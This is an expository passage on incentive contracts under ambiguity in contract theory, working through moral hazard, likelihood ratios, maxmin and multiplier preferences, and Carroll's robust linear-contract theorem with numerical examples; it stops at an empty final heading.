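# Incentive contracts under ambiguity for agents whose behaviour is only partly observable

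## What is a hidden-action contract, and what does ambiguity change?

In a hidden-action contract, a principal pays an agent according to results because she cannot observe his actions. For example, a landowner sees the harvest but not how the tenant farmed, and an insurer sees the claim but not how carefully the policyholder drove. The agent bears the burden of his effort while the principal collects most of what it yields, so he may prefer a different action from the one she wants. Economists call this problem moral hazard. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) names employees, lawyers, doctors and chief executives among the agents the theory covers. In *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) give the example of an AI system that writes marketing material for a payment tied to profit or audience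 engagement.

In the textbook model, the principal cannot see which action the agent takes, but she knows every action open to him, what each would cost him, and how likely each is to produce any given result. Her best contract relies on all of this knowledge. Ambiguity is uncertainty that a person does not describe by a single probability distribution, and a principal who faces it lacks some of that knowledge. A contract that is optimal in the textbook model can then serve her very badly.

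### The principal's problem

The principal moves first and offers a payment rule, which sets a payment w(y) for each possible output y. The agent accepts or refuses. If he accepts, he chooses an action a at a private cost c(a). His action determines only the probability of each output. The principal sees y, pays w(y) and keeps the rest.

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, building on work by James Mirrlees, wrote her problem as a maximisation under constraints. In the version with two risk-neutral parties, who care only about average gains, she picks the action a that she would like the agent to take, together with the payments that will bring it about, so as to maximise

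E[y − w(y) | a]

subject to:

- E[w(y) | a] − c(a) ≥ E[w(y) | a′] − c(a′) for every other action a′ (the incentive constraint);
- E[w(y) | a] − c(a) ≥ U (the participation constraint);
- w(y) ≥ 0 for every y (limited liability).

Here E[ · | a] is the average under the probabilities that action a produces, and U is what the agent would get by refusing the contract. The principal cannot order the agent to take a, so the incentive constraint requires that he prefer a to every other action. The participation constraint requires that accepting the contract be at least as good for him as refusing it. The limited-liability constraint is there because most agents cannot pay their employers large sums when things go badly.

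Early treatments replaced the incentive constraint with the condition that the slope of the agent's utility be zero at the chosen action. Mirrlees showed that this shortcut fails in general. Grossman and Hart's *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (1983) proposed a two-step procedure that avoids it. The first step finds, for each action, the cheapest payments that would lead the agent to choose it. The second compares the actions at these minimum costs and picks the one that leaves the principal with the most. With finitely many actions and risk-neutral parties, finding the cheapest payments for each action is a small linear programme.

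### A worked example

Suppose output can be 0, 100 or 200. The agent can work or shirk, and he gets nothing if he refuses the contract (U = 0).

| | Output 0 | Output 100 | Output 200 | Mean output | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 100 | 25 |
| Shirk | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Likelihood ratio (work ÷ shirk) | 0.28 | 5 | infinite | | |

Shirking is easy to price. The principal pays nothing, the agent shirks, and she keeps 10 on average. To get work she must satisfy the incentive constraint, which after collecting terms reads

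0.4 w(100) + 0.25 w(200) − 0.65 w(0) ≥ 25.

Paying anything at output 0 weakens the incentive to work, since shirking produces that output far more often than work does, so w(0) = 0. If she pays only when output is 100, she must pay 62.5 each time, an average of 31.25 when the agent works. If she pays only when output is 200, she must pay 100 each time, but this happens a quarter of the time when the agent works, so the average is only 25. No mixture of the two is cheaper. Her best contract therefore pays 100 when output is 200 and nothing otherwise. The agent works, and she keeps 100 − 25 = 75 on average.

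The agent is indifferent between working, which brings him 25 on average and costs him 25, and shirking, which brings and costs him nothing. Models usually assume that he breaks ties in the principal's favour, which Dütting and colleagues justify by noting that a tiny change in the payments would make him strictly prefer working. The participation constraint is satisfied automatically, because an agent who can shirk at no cost and never receives a negative payment can always get at least zero.

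The principal gets the whole gain from work, 100 of output less 25 of cost, because in this example shirking never produces 200, so a bonus at 200 never rewards a shirker. If shirking instead produced 200 one time in twenty, and the probability of 0 fell to 0.85, the bonus would have to rise to 125 and the average payment to 31.25, which is 6.25 more than the agent's cost. *The cost of moral hazard and limited liability in the principal-agent problem* (Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues, 2010) traces such surpluses to limited liability. Without limited liability, a principal facing a risk-neutral agent can always take the whole gain.

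She could do so by selling him the project. The agent pays 75 up front and keeps all the output. Working then leaves him 100 − 75 − 25 = 0 on average and shirking leaves him 10 − 75 = −65, so he works. The sale would also protect her from not knowing what he might do, because she keeps the 75 whatever happens. Limited liability rules out the sale, since the agent would lose 75 when output is 0. The principal must therefore hold a stake in the outcome, and so in what the agent can do.

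### Why the payment sits on one outcome

The likelihood ratio of an outcome is its probability under work divided by its probability under shirking. It measures how strongly the outcome speaks for work, and it explains the lopsided shape of the contract. Consider one unit of average payment, promised at some output y. Part of its incentive effect leaks away, because a shirking agent would sometimes collect it too. What remains is

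1 − (probability of y under shirk ÷ probability of y under work).

This ratio is 1 at output 200, 0.8 at output 100, and −2.6 at output 0. To cover the agent's cost of 25, the principal must pay 25/1 = 25 on average if she pays only at output 200, or 25/0.8 = 31.25 if she pays only at output 100. Neither party minds risk, so she has no reason to spread the payment across outputs and pays only at output 200, where the ratio is highest. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability*, prove the general result for two effort levels, which is that the agent receives nothing at any outcome whose likelihood ratio is below the maximum.

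A risk-averse agent would demand compensation for a gamble with one big prize, so the principal spreads payments over many outcomes. How far each payment departs from a flat wage still depends on the same expression, one minus the inverse likelihood ratio. Holmström compares the result to statistical inference, because the agent earns more after evidence of effort and less after evidence against it. He notes that this is odd, since in the model the principal already knows from the contract which action the agent will choose and has nothing to infer from output. The payments track the evidence because that is the cheapest way to deter shirking.

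The size of the output matters only as evidence of effort. If a middling result were stronger evidence of effort than an excellent one, the best contract could pay more for the middling result.

### One unlisted action

Suppose the agent has one more action, which the principal has not thought of. It costs the agent nothing and yields 200 with probability 1/100 and 0 otherwise. It could be a reckless gamble or a trick that occasionally works.

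Under the contract above, this action earns the agent 100 × 1/100 = 1 on average at no cost, whereas working leaves him with 0, so he stops working. The principal now receives 200 and pays out 100 only once in a hundred times, and her average profit drops from 75 to 1. If the costless action succeeded with a smaller probability ε > 0, the agent would still prefer it to working, and the principal's average profit would fall to 100ε.

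The agent was indifferent, so even a slightly better option would change his choice. A larger bonus helps, but only up to a point. With a bonus of 120, work leaves the agent 5 ahead, so he would switch to a free action only if it had more than a 1 in 24 chance of producing 200. An action just above that threshold would still leave the principal with little more than 3. The bonus at 200 is cheap for her because work is the only action on her list that ever reaches 200, but actions missing from the list might reach it too.

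If the principal had known about the one-in-a-hundred action, she could have solved the problem with all three actions and offered payments of about 8.6 at output 100 and 86.2 at output 200. The agent would then work, and she would keep about 74.1, which is less than 1 below what she would keep if the action didn't exist. Not knowing about the action costs her about 73 more.

Contracts in practice show the same weakness. Holmström discusses an example by Mirrlees in which the agent can shift only the mean of a bell-shaped output distribution. In theory, harshly punishing output below a threshold then comes arbitrarily close to the ideal outcome. But such schemes perform poorly when the agent has even one more choice to make. A salesperson with a monthly target who can watch her own progress may push late sales into the next month if she has already met the target or can no longer reach it.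 Dütting and colleagues likewise say that the main drawbacks of optimal contracts include their reliance on exact costs and probabilities and their sensitivity to small changes in these.

### Risk and ambiguity

A principal who worries about unlisted actions could attach probabilities to them. Suppose she is sure that the one-in-a-hundred action is the only possible surprise, and believes the agent has it with probability q. Her original contract is then worth 75 − 74q on average, and the revised one is worth about 74.1 whether or not the agent has the action, so she should switch if q exceeds roughly 1.2 per cent. This is a problem of risk, and the standard theory handles it. The difficulty arises when she can neither assign a value to q nor list the possible surprises.

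Economists often trace the distinction to Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated measurable "risk" from unmeasurable "uncertainty". But Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, point out that Knight meant only that uncertainty lacks objective probabilities. He thought people still estimate the odds and act on their estimates as they would on any other odds. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, contributed most to the argument that people may not act this way.

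One of Ellsberg's thought experiments uses two urns. Urn I holds 100 balls, red and black, in an undisclosed proportion. Urn II holds exactly 50 red and 50 black. Someone who bets on a colour and draws it wins $100. Most people do not care which colour they bet on, in either urn. But they would rather bet on red from Urn II than on red from Urn I, and likewise for black. No single probability of drawing red from Urn I fits both preferences, because the first implies that red has a chance below one half in that urn and the second implies the same of black, yet the two chances must add up to one.

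Ellsberg collected his first answers informally, and a minority of people preferred the unknown urn. Later experiments confirmed the majority pattern, as Machina and Siniscalchi report. Scholars disagreed about whether the pattern is reasonable. Leonard Savage, whose axioms imply that a rational person acts on some probability, saw the axioms as a standard to live up to, and Howard Raiffa was inclined to think that people who break them need more practice. Ellsberg replied that many careful people keep their choices even after someone explains the conflict with the axioms. He described these people as acting as if bad outcomes were somewhat likelier than their best estimates suggest, without actually expecting the worst. Rules that judge a contract by its worst case, or by some milder cautious standard, formalise this attitude.

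The urn has only 101 possible compositions, and anyone can list them. A principal usually knows less than this about her agent. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) describes an action only by its cost and the probability distribution of output it produces. The principal knows some of the actions available to the agent and accepts that he may have any others as well. To use a prior, she would have to spread probability over all possible sets of actions, and the resulting contract would depend on how she spread it.

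Experience may not help the principal much either. Kellner (2017), in *The principal-agent problem with smooth ambiguity*, gives the example of a firm that hires a scientist to develop a new production technique, where neither side can say with confidence how effort will translate into results. He also takes up Paolo Ghirardato's 1994 point that even in a routine job, only the action the agent actually takes leaves a record. A firm whose staff have always worked under one bonus scheme has data on what they do under that scheme and very little on what they would do under another. Yet the incentive constraint compares the agent's action with those untried alternatives, and a likelihood ratio needs a probability for each of them.

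A principal who insists on a Bayesian approach can still always write down a prior. But Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who in 1987 offered an explanation of why simple contracts are so common, suspected that no traditional Bayesian model could properly capture the robustness that makes these contracts popular. Carroll quotes them at the start of his own analysis, which uses no prior.

### What the principal can observe

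How much ambiguity about the agent's options hurts the principal depends on what she can observe. If she sees the action itself, she can use what Holmstrom calls a forcing contract, which pays 25 for work and nothing for anything else. She keeps 75, just as before, and the unlisted action never earns the agent a payment, even when it produces 200. Occasional checks also work. If she can check one time in ten, she can pay 250 each time she finds him working, which still averages 25 and gives him no reason to do anything else.

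More often she sees only a signal of the action, such as output. Holmstrom proved that an extra signal, however noisy, is valuable exactly when it carries information about the action that output does not. Limited liability weakens this result. Chaigneau and colleagues show that a signal is worthless if it only distinguishes between cases in which the agent already receives nothing, because the principal cannot lower his pay further. In the worked example, the fully informed principal already takes the entire gain, so no extra signal could benefit her. A principal who fears lucky gambles, however, could benefit greatly from evidence that distinguished a 200 earned by work from a 200 won by chance. She would struggle to calculate how much, because she would need probabilities for actions that she cannot list.

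In other cases the signal reflects only part of what the agent does, or picks up activity that has no value to the principal. In Holmström's minimal example, the agent divides his effort between a useful task, e₁, and manipulation, e₂. The principal values only e₁, but her measure records e₁ + e₂. The measure contains no noise, so taking more readings or more accurate ones would not improve it, and any bonus attached to it pays for manipulation at the same rate as for work. A high figure may therefore reflect only manipulation, whereas in the worked example output was what the principal wanted, so a high figure was good news for her however the agent achieved it.

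## How can a principal rank contracts without a single probability distribution?

A principal who cannot assign probabilities to what the agent might do still has to choose a contract. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices, and these can rank contracts differently even in a simple case. Two contracts from the worked example illustrate this. The first pays a bonus of 104 when output is 200 and nothing otherwise, which makes the agent strictly prefer working to shirking. The second is a linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of output, here one half.

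The principal treats two technologies as possible. A technology is the set of actions available to the agent, each with its cost and its distribution of output. In the known technology, the agent can only work or shirk. In the other, he can also take a free gamble that yields 200 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise.

Under the bonus, the agent nets an average of 26 − 25 = 1 from working and 10.4 from gambling, so he gambles if he can. The principal then keeps an average of 0.1 × (200 − 104) = 9.6, compared with 100 − 26 = 74 when he works. Under the half share, the agent nets an average of 25 from working, 10 from gambling and 5 from shirking. He therefore works whether or not he can gamble, and the principal keeps an average of 50.

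| Principal's expected payoff | Known technology | Known technology plus gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 104 | 74 | 9.6 |
| Half share | 50 | 50 |

V(w, t) is the principal's expected payoff from contract w when the technology is t. If she gave the gamble a probability of 0.2, the bonus would be worth 0.8 × 74 + 0.2 × 9.6 = 61.1 and she would choose it. She would switch to the share once that probability passed 24/64.4, or about 0.37. The rules that follow are for a principal who cannot settle on a single probability.

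### The worst case over a set of probabilities

The maxmin rule ranks contracts by their lowest expected payoff over everything the principal treats as possible. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave the rule its standard form. The principal has a set C of probability distributions p over the technologies, and a contract is worth

min over p in C of E_p[V(w, t)].

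If C contains every distribution, each contract's minimum is its payoff under the worst technology. The bonus then guarantees 9.6 and the share 50, so the principal picks the share. A narrower set can reverse this. If she is sure that the gamble's probability lies between 0.1 and 0.3, the bonus guarantees 54.7 and she prefers it. If the range is 0.1 to 0.5, the bonus guarantees 41.8 and she prefers the share.

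The rule follows from a change to one axiom of expected utility theory. The independence axiom requires that if a person prefers f to g, she also prefers a coin toss between f and h to a coin toss between g and h, whatever h is. Ellsberg's unknown urn shows why her preferences might violate this. If she lets a fair coin decide whether she bets on red or on black, she wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so mixing the two ambiguous bets removes the ambiguity. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore keep independence only where h pays the same in every state and so cannot hedge anything. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which requires that someone indifferent between two options like a mixture of them at least as much as either. Together with the usual requirements (complete and transitive preferences, continuity, and preferring what is better in every state), these axioms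 hold exactly when the person maximises her minimum expected utility over some closed, convex set C of probability distributions.

Schmeidler (1989) had taken a related route, in which a person weighs events by a capacity v, a measure whose values need not add up the way probabilities do. Order the technologies from the best payoff x₁ down to the worst xₙ, and let Aᵢ be the event that one of the best i is the true one. The value of the contract, called its Choquet expected utility, is

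Σ xᵢ [v(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ₋₁)], with v(A₀) = 0.

Suppose the principal gives the known technology a weight of 0.5 and the gamble a weight of 0.1, and leaves 0.4 unassigned. The bonus is then worth 74 × 0.5 + 9.6 × 0.5 = 41.8, the same as under maxmin with the range from 0.1 to 0.5. The two rules agree whenever the capacity is convex, which roughly means that a combined event weighs at least as much as its parts together. The set C then contains every distribution that gives each event at least its weight.

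### Milder forms of caution

Maxmin treats every distribution in C alike and ignores those outside it. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, replaced this sharp boundary with a penalty c(p), so that a contract is worth

min over p of { E_p[V(w, t)] + c(p) }.

One can picture an opponent who chooses the distribution that hurts the principal most but incurs a penalty c(p) for using it. If the penalty is zero inside C and infinite outside, the formula is maxmin. If it is infinite everywhere except at one distribution, the formula is ordinary expected payoff. Sinander (2024) points out in *Optimism, Overconfidence, and Moral Hazard* that the hidden-action problem has a similar structure. An agent who faces a contract also chooses a distribution of output subject to a penalty, but he does so to maximise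 his own payoff.

The most widely used penalty comes from the macroeconomists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who in 2001 proposed what are now called multiplier preferences. The principal has a best guess q that she does not fully trust, and the penalty grows with the distance from it:

c(p) = θ R(p‖q), where R(p‖q) = Σ p(t) ln[p(t)/q(t)].

R is the relative entropy of p with respect to q, and a larger θ means more trust in q. Suppose q gives the gamble a probability of 0.2 and θ is 20. For the bonus, the opponent does best by raising that probability to about 0.86. The expected payoff is then 18.5 and the penalty is 20.3, so the bonus is worth 38.8. The share brings 50 under any distribution, so the opponent gains nothing by moving away from q and the share is worth the full 50.

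Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, have no opponent. Their decision maker puts weights μ(t) on the possible models and averages a function φ of the expected utility under each:

Σ μ(t) φ(V(w, t)).

A concave φ makes her averse to ambiguity, because a bad model then lowers the sum by more than an equally distant good one raises it. With a weight of 0.2 on the gamble and φ(x) = −exp(−x/20), the sure payoff that she would accept in place of the bonus is

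−20 ln(0.8 e^(−74/20) + 0.2 e^(−9.6/20)) ≈ 38.8.

This equals the multiplier value, as it would for any payoffs. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) builds on this identity and proves that a criterion can be written both as an average of this kind and with a penalty only if φ is exponential and the penalty is relative entropy.

The ranking depends on the scale θ. The bonus is worth 17.6 when θ is 5 and 57.4 when θ is 100, and it overtakes the share when θ is about 38.5. Strzalecki suggests measuring θ from choices in Ellsberg's experiment. Suppose output is in dollars and the principal is neutral towards known risks. If θ is 20, she would pay $50 for a $100 bet on the known urn but less than $14 for the same bet on the unknown urn. If θ is 38.5, she would pay about $24 for the unknown bet. So a principal who would pay $35 for it, for example, should choose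 the bonus if she thinks the gamble has a probability of about 0.2.

Neither formula discounts ordinary risk. V is a plain average, so the principal values the half share at 50 even though it brings her nothing a quarter of the time. Treating ambiguity differently from known risk distinguishes ambiguity aversion from risk aversion. Strzalecki notes that a person with multiplier preferences would look just like a more risk-averse maximiser of expected utility unless we could also observe her choices among gambles with known odds.

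The size of the stakes also affects the ranking. If every payoff in the table were a tenth as large, a principal with θ = 20 would value the bonus at 5.9 and the share at 5, and so choose the bonus. A maxmin principal would choose the share at any scale. Whether a principal should be less cautious when stakes are smaller is a matter of taste, though this seems reasonable for a firm that can absorb small losses.

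### Unranked contracts and regret

All these rules rank every pair of contracts. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, which first circulated in 1986, gives up that requirement. His decision maker has a set of distributions, as in maxmin, but she prefers w to w′ only if

E_p[V(w, t)] > E_p[V(w′, t)] for every p in the set.

When the probability that the agent has the gamble may be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, the bonus is worth between 41.8 and 67.6. It beats the half share under some of these distributions and loses under others, so the principal cannot rank them. To settle such cases, Bewley assumes inertia, meaning that she keeps her current contract unless an alternative is better under every distribution. Suppose she currently pays the agent nothing and rules out no distribution. She gets 10 if he can only shirk and at most 20 if he can gamble. She would accept the half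 share, which brings 50 either way, but not the bonus, which brings only 9.6 if he has the gamble.

Bewley claims only that rationality permits inertia, not that it requires it. He concedes that a theory that leaves many choices open may seem defective, but suspects that real decisions are often indeterminate. The drawback for contract design is that the principal's choice can depend on which contract she happened to start with.

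Minimax regret restores a complete ranking by a different comparison. The regret of a contract under a technology is the gap between its payoff and the best that any contract on the menu M would have brought. The principal minimises the largest gap:

max over t of { max over w′ in M of V(w′, t) − V(w, t) }.

The bonus has a regret of 50 − 9.6 = 40.4 if the agent has the gamble, and the share has a regret of 74 − 50 = 24 if he does not, so the principal picks the share. But regret depends on which other options are available. Suppose there were a third option that brought 95 under the known technology and 0 if the agent could gamble, though no contract in the example could do this. The share's largest regret would rise to 45, while the bonus's would stay at 40.4. The principal would now pick the bonus over the share, even though she would reject the third option, which has a regret of 50.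 *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) treats such reversals as the behavioural sign that a person perceives ambiguity. A firm might find it harder to defend a pay scheme if its choice depended on an option it rejected.

### Is the worst case a sensible standard?

Most results on robust contracts use the maxmin rule, and critics object first to its pessimism. With C unrestricted, the principal gives up 24 under the known technology to insure against the gamble, even if she thinks the gamble has one chance in a thousand. Defenders can answer that the rule does not require her to expect the worst, and that she may exclude distributions she does not find credible. If she caps the gamble's probability at 0.1, the bonus guarantees 67.6 and she chooses the bonus.

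Now suppose demand might collapse, in which case every action would yield 0. Both contracts then guarantee 0, so maxmin cannot separate them, although they differ widely whenever demand holds up. Puppe and Schlag (2006) find that John Milnor's 1954 axioms for maxmin require a decision maker to focus on the worst state only if the payoffs achievable in different states overlap. If payoffs in some states are always lower than in all others, she may ignore those states without breaking the axioms. The principal could therefore ignore the collapse and compare the contracts in the other states. Carroll's principal avoids the problem because she is certain that the agent has some productive action.

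These answers depend heavily on the choice of C, which can look arbitrary. Neither contract in the table is the best one against the two technologies. If the principal pays 40 for any positive output, the agent gets 5 from working and 4 from either shirking or gambling, so he works and she keeps 70 under either technology. Suppose she admits a third technology, in which the agent has the known actions and a free action that yields 100 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. Under the payment of 40, that action earns him 8, so he takes it and she keeps 12. The half share still brings her 50, so adding one technology to the uncertainty set has changed the maxmin choice.

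Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem is a partial defence, since it derives C from a person's preferences and shows that only one set fits them. This is more useful to an economist who observes the principal's choices than to a principal who wants advice. Klibanoff and colleagues add that the set does not separate what a person knows from how cautious she is. They ask how the best contract would change if the agent became more averse to ambiguity than the principal while both kept the same information. In a maxmin model, nobody knows how to enlarge the agent's set to represent his new attitude without also changing his information. Their own model represents the change by varying φ and holding μ fixed. Kellner notes that this separation assumes one can observe how people bet on which probabilities are correct. Larry Epstein criticised the model in 2010 with a series of thought experiments, and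 *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* replies that the model handles them without difficulty.

Two other approaches reduce the discretion. Carroll allows every technology that contains the known actions, so the principal only has to list the actions she knows, but she must then guard against a great many unknown ones. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* starts from a set of plausible models and penalises distributions by their distance from that set. The set therefore need not contain the true distribution, but the principal must also choose the strength of the penalty.

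Updating can also make the principal reverse her choice whatever she learns. Suppose she knows that the gamble has a probability of 0.2, and an inspector will report "pass" or "fail", each with probability one half. She has no idea how the reports relate to the gamble. Before the report, she values the bonus at 61.1 and prefers it to the share. After "fail", the gamble's probability could be anything from 0 to 0.4, because the inspector might give that report in none of the cases with a gamble or in all of them. The bonus then guarantees only 48.2, so she prefers the share. The same reasoning applies after "pass". Because she can foresee the reversal, she would pay up to 11 to keep the inspector away.

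Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that consistency can be restored if the principal's initial set of beliefs already contains every combination of the beliefs she might hold later. Here that set would include an overall probability of 0.4, so she would choose the share from the start, but she would be guarding against a probability she had ruled out. Bewley's inertia works better here, because the two contracts are incomparable after either report and she keeps the bonus as planned. Minimax regret has a similar problem, since Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, find it unclear whether the menu should include opportunities that have already passed. These difficulties matter most in long relationships, and a contract that binds both sides before any news arrives avoids them.

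### Who is uncertain, and about what

The free gamble is an action the principal did not know the agent had. She may instead be unsure what a familiar action produces, what it costs the agent, or how to interpret her signal. The next table changes one feature of the known technology at a time, and only the agent knows about the change.

| Subject of the ambiguity | Possible surprise | Bonus of 104 | Half share |
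|---|---|---|---|
| Available actions | A free gamble yields 200 one time in ten | 9.6 | 50 |
| Results of actions | Work yields 200 one time in eight and 100 five times in eight | 10 | 43.75 |
| Costs | Work costs the agent 35 | 10 | 50 |
| Meaning of signals | A free trick records 200 one time in ten when true output is 0 | −10.4 | 50 |

The agent shirks under the bonus in the second and third cases. The principal loses money only in the last case, where she pays for output that does not exist. She would also lose money under the half share if the trick succeeded often enough to tempt the agent away from work.

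Contract models differ in what they treat as ambiguous and for whom. In Carroll's model, the agent knows which actions are available, but the principal is unsure. *Robust Contracts in Continuous Time* (Miao and Rivera, 2016) assumes that the agent knows the distribution of cash flows that his effort produces, while the principal suspects that her model of it is slightly wrong and applies multiplier preferences. Miao and Rivera contrast this with a 2012 model by Martin Szydlowski, in which the principal is unsure of the agent's cost of effort. In Kellner's model, both parties are unsure what the actions produce and give the possibilities the same weights, but only the agent dislikes the ambiguity.

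If the agent shares the principal's uncertainty, his doubts enter the incentive constraint. Suppose neither party knows whether work yields 200 one time in four or one time in eight. An agent who judges by the worst case expects only 13 from the bonus, less than his cost of 25, so he shirks even if the more favourable figure is true. If only the principal were cautious, her caution would change which contract she offers but not how the agent responds to it.

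Two parties with the same uncertainty set can also have different worst cases. In *Moral Hazard, Dynamic Incentives, and Ambiguous Perceptions*, Dumav (2021) has both parties judge by their worst cases and notes that these can differ because the parties want different things. Under the bonus contract, for example, the principal keeps 100 when output is 100 but only 96 when it is 200. If both are unsure how a working agent's successes divide between the two levels, the agent's worst case is that 200 is rare, and the principal's is that it is common.

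## Which contract guarantees the most when the agent may have unknown actions?

Suppose the agent in the running example can work or shirk, but may also have any other action. Under the maxmin rule, the principal does best to pay him half the output. This guarantees her 25 on average, and no other single contract guarantees more. The example illustrates a theorem Carroll published in 2015, which shows that some linear contract gives the principal the highest guarantee, whatever actions she knows about.

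In Carroll's model, the principal knows some of the actions available to the agent and considers possible every technology, or set of actions, that includes them. An unknown action may have any distribution of output and any non-negative cost. Both parties are risk-neutral, payments cannot be negative and the lowest possible output is 0. At least one known action must produce more on average than it costs, since otherwise the principal would have no reason to hire the agent. A contract's guarantee is the principal's lowest expected payoff over all these technologies.

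### What a share of output guarantees

Let S(w) be the most the agent can secure from the known actions under contract w, after costs. Under the half share, S(w) is 25, his net payoff from working.

Unknown actions only add to the agent's options, so whatever he picks leaves him with at least S(w). Costs are never negative, so his average payment is also at least S(w). If his share of output is α, the principal keeps (1 − α)/α for every unit she pays him. Her average payoff is therefore

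E[y − w(y)] = ((1 − α)/α) × E[w(y)] ≥ ((1 − α)/α) × S(w).

Under the half share, the principal earns exactly as much as she pays the agent, so she can count on at least 25 without knowing what the agent is doing.

The principal cannot count on more than this. Suppose the agent has a free action with a mean output just above 50, whatever the distribution. It pays him just over 25, so he prefers it to working, and the principal also gets just over 25. In the worst case, then, the agent can produce half as much as he would by working, without any effort.

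A bonus gives a much weaker guarantee. Suppose the principal pays b when output is 200 and nothing otherwise. Working is then worth b/4 − 25 to the agent. A free gamble that yields 200 with probability p and 0 otherwise is worth pb to him, which matches working when p = 1/4 − 25/b. If he gambles, the principal keeps

p(200 − b) = 75 − b/4 − 5000/b.

This is highest, at about 4.3, when b is about 141. She would do better to pay nothing. An unpaid agent is indifferent among his costless actions, and if he breaks ties in her favour, she gets at least the 10 that shirking produces. If he might break ties against her, she can still secure almost 10 by paying him a tiny share.

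### Why no contract does better

*Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof of Carroll's theorem. The proof starts from an arbitrary contract and constructs a linear one with at least as high a guarantee.

Number the possible outputs y₁ = 0 up to yₙ, and let wᵢ be the payment at yᵢ. Only the action that the agent actually chooses affects the principal, so it is enough to consider technologies with one unknown action. Imagine an opponent who designs that action to hurt her. He chooses its probabilities πᵢ and its cost c so as to

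minimise Σ πᵢ(yᵢ − wᵢ)

subject to Σ πᵢwᵢ − c ≥ S(w), Σ πᵢ = 1, πᵢ ≥ 0 and c ≥ 0.

The first constraint makes the agent willing to take the action. This is a linear programme, and every linear programme with a finite solution has a dual, a second problem with the same optimal value. The dual here is to choose two numbers, λ and μ, so as to

maximise λS(w) + μ

subject to λwᵢ + μ ≤ yᵢ − wᵢ for every i, and λ ≥ 0.

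The constraint means that, at every output, the principal keeps at least μ plus λ times what she pays. Since she pays at least S(w) on average, she keeps at least λS(w) + μ on average. By duality, the largest lower bound of this kind equals her guarantee.

Now take the best λ and μ for the contract w, and raise the payment at every output until the constraint holds with equality:

ŵᵢ = (yᵢ − μ)/(1 + λ).

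No payment has fallen, so the agent can secure at least as much as before. The same λ and μ still satisfy the constraints. The new guarantee is therefore at least λS(ŵ) + μ, which is at least λS(w) + μ, the old guarantee.

The new contract pays a share 1/(1 + λ) of output plus a fixed sum −μ/(1 + λ). This sum cannot be negative, because the constraint at output 0 requires μ ≤ −(1 + λ)w₁ ≤ 0. Dropping the fixed sum saves the principal money without changing the agent's choice. The remaining contract is linear and guarantees her at least as much as w, which completes the proof.

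The principal can gain by raising payments. The contract that pays 40 for any positive output did best against the two technologies considered earlier. Under this contract, the agent secures 5 by working. The worst unknown action is free and yields 100 with probability 1/8 and 0 otherwise, which leaves the principal with 60/8 = 7.5. Here λ is 60/40 = 1.5 and μ is 0, so the improved contract pays the agent a share of 1/2.5 = 0.4 of output. The only change is that he gets 80 instead of 40 when output is 200. He then secures 15 instead of 5, and the principal's guarantee rises from 7.5 to 1.5 × 15 = 22.5.

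Carroll's own proof uses a graph with output on the horizontal axis, payment on the vertical axis, and the contract drawn as a curve. Any action corresponds to a point at its mean output and mean payment. These points fill the region that a string pulled tight around the curve would enclose. The agent never takes an action whose mean payment is below S(w), so points below that height can be ignored. The principal's payoff is the horizontal coordinate minus the vertical one, so her worst remaining point is on the left edge of the region, at height S(w). In the example, this point has a mean output of 12.5 and a mean payment of 5.

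The improved contract is a supporting line, a straight line that touches the region at that point and has the whole curve on or below it. In the example, it runs from the origin through the payment of 40 at output 100 and reaches 80 at output 200. Kambhampati and colleagues note that the two proofs are the same at a deeper level.

### The best share

It remains to choose the share. Suppose the known action that the agent likes best has mean output m and cost c. A share α then guarantees

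((1 − α)/α) × (αm − c) = m + c − αm − c/α.

A larger share gives more output away, but it also makes the agent's secure payoff larger relative to his share. The two effects balance when m = c/α², so

best share = √(c/m), and guarantee = (√m − √c)².

If the principal knows several actions, she picks the one with the largest √m − √c and sets the agent's share for that action. Working gives √100 − √25 = 5, which means a guarantee of 25 with a share of 1/2. Shirking gives √10, which means a guarantee of 10 with no pay.

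| Contract | Agent secures | Worst unknown action (free) | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay | 0 | None worse than shirking | 10 |
| Bonus of 100 at output 200 | 0 | 200 with a tiny probability | 0 |
| Bonus of 141 at output 200 | 10.4 | 200 with probability 0.07 | 4.3 |
| 40 for any positive output | 5 | 100 with probability 1/8 | 7.5 |
| Share of 0.4 | 15 | Mean output 37.5 | 22.5 |
| Share of 0.5 | 25 | Mean output 50 | 25 |
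| Share of 0.7 | 45 | Mean output 64.3 | 19.3 |

The half share is the only contract that guarantees 25. Carroll shows that every optimal contract is linear if each known action, apart from doing nothing, can produce every possible output. Working can produce all three outputs. Shirking fails this condition because it never produces 200, but that does not affect the result here, since a contract that leads the agent to shirk cannot guarantee more than 10.

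The known action with the largest surplus does not always give the largest guarantee. Suppose the agent could also work lightly, with a mean output of 64 and a cost of 4. The surplus is 60, compared with 75 from full work. But √64 − √4 = 6, so the principal should offer a share of 1/4, which guarantees 36. Costly effort requires a large share, and the principal pays that share on whatever the agent produces.

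### What the result depends on

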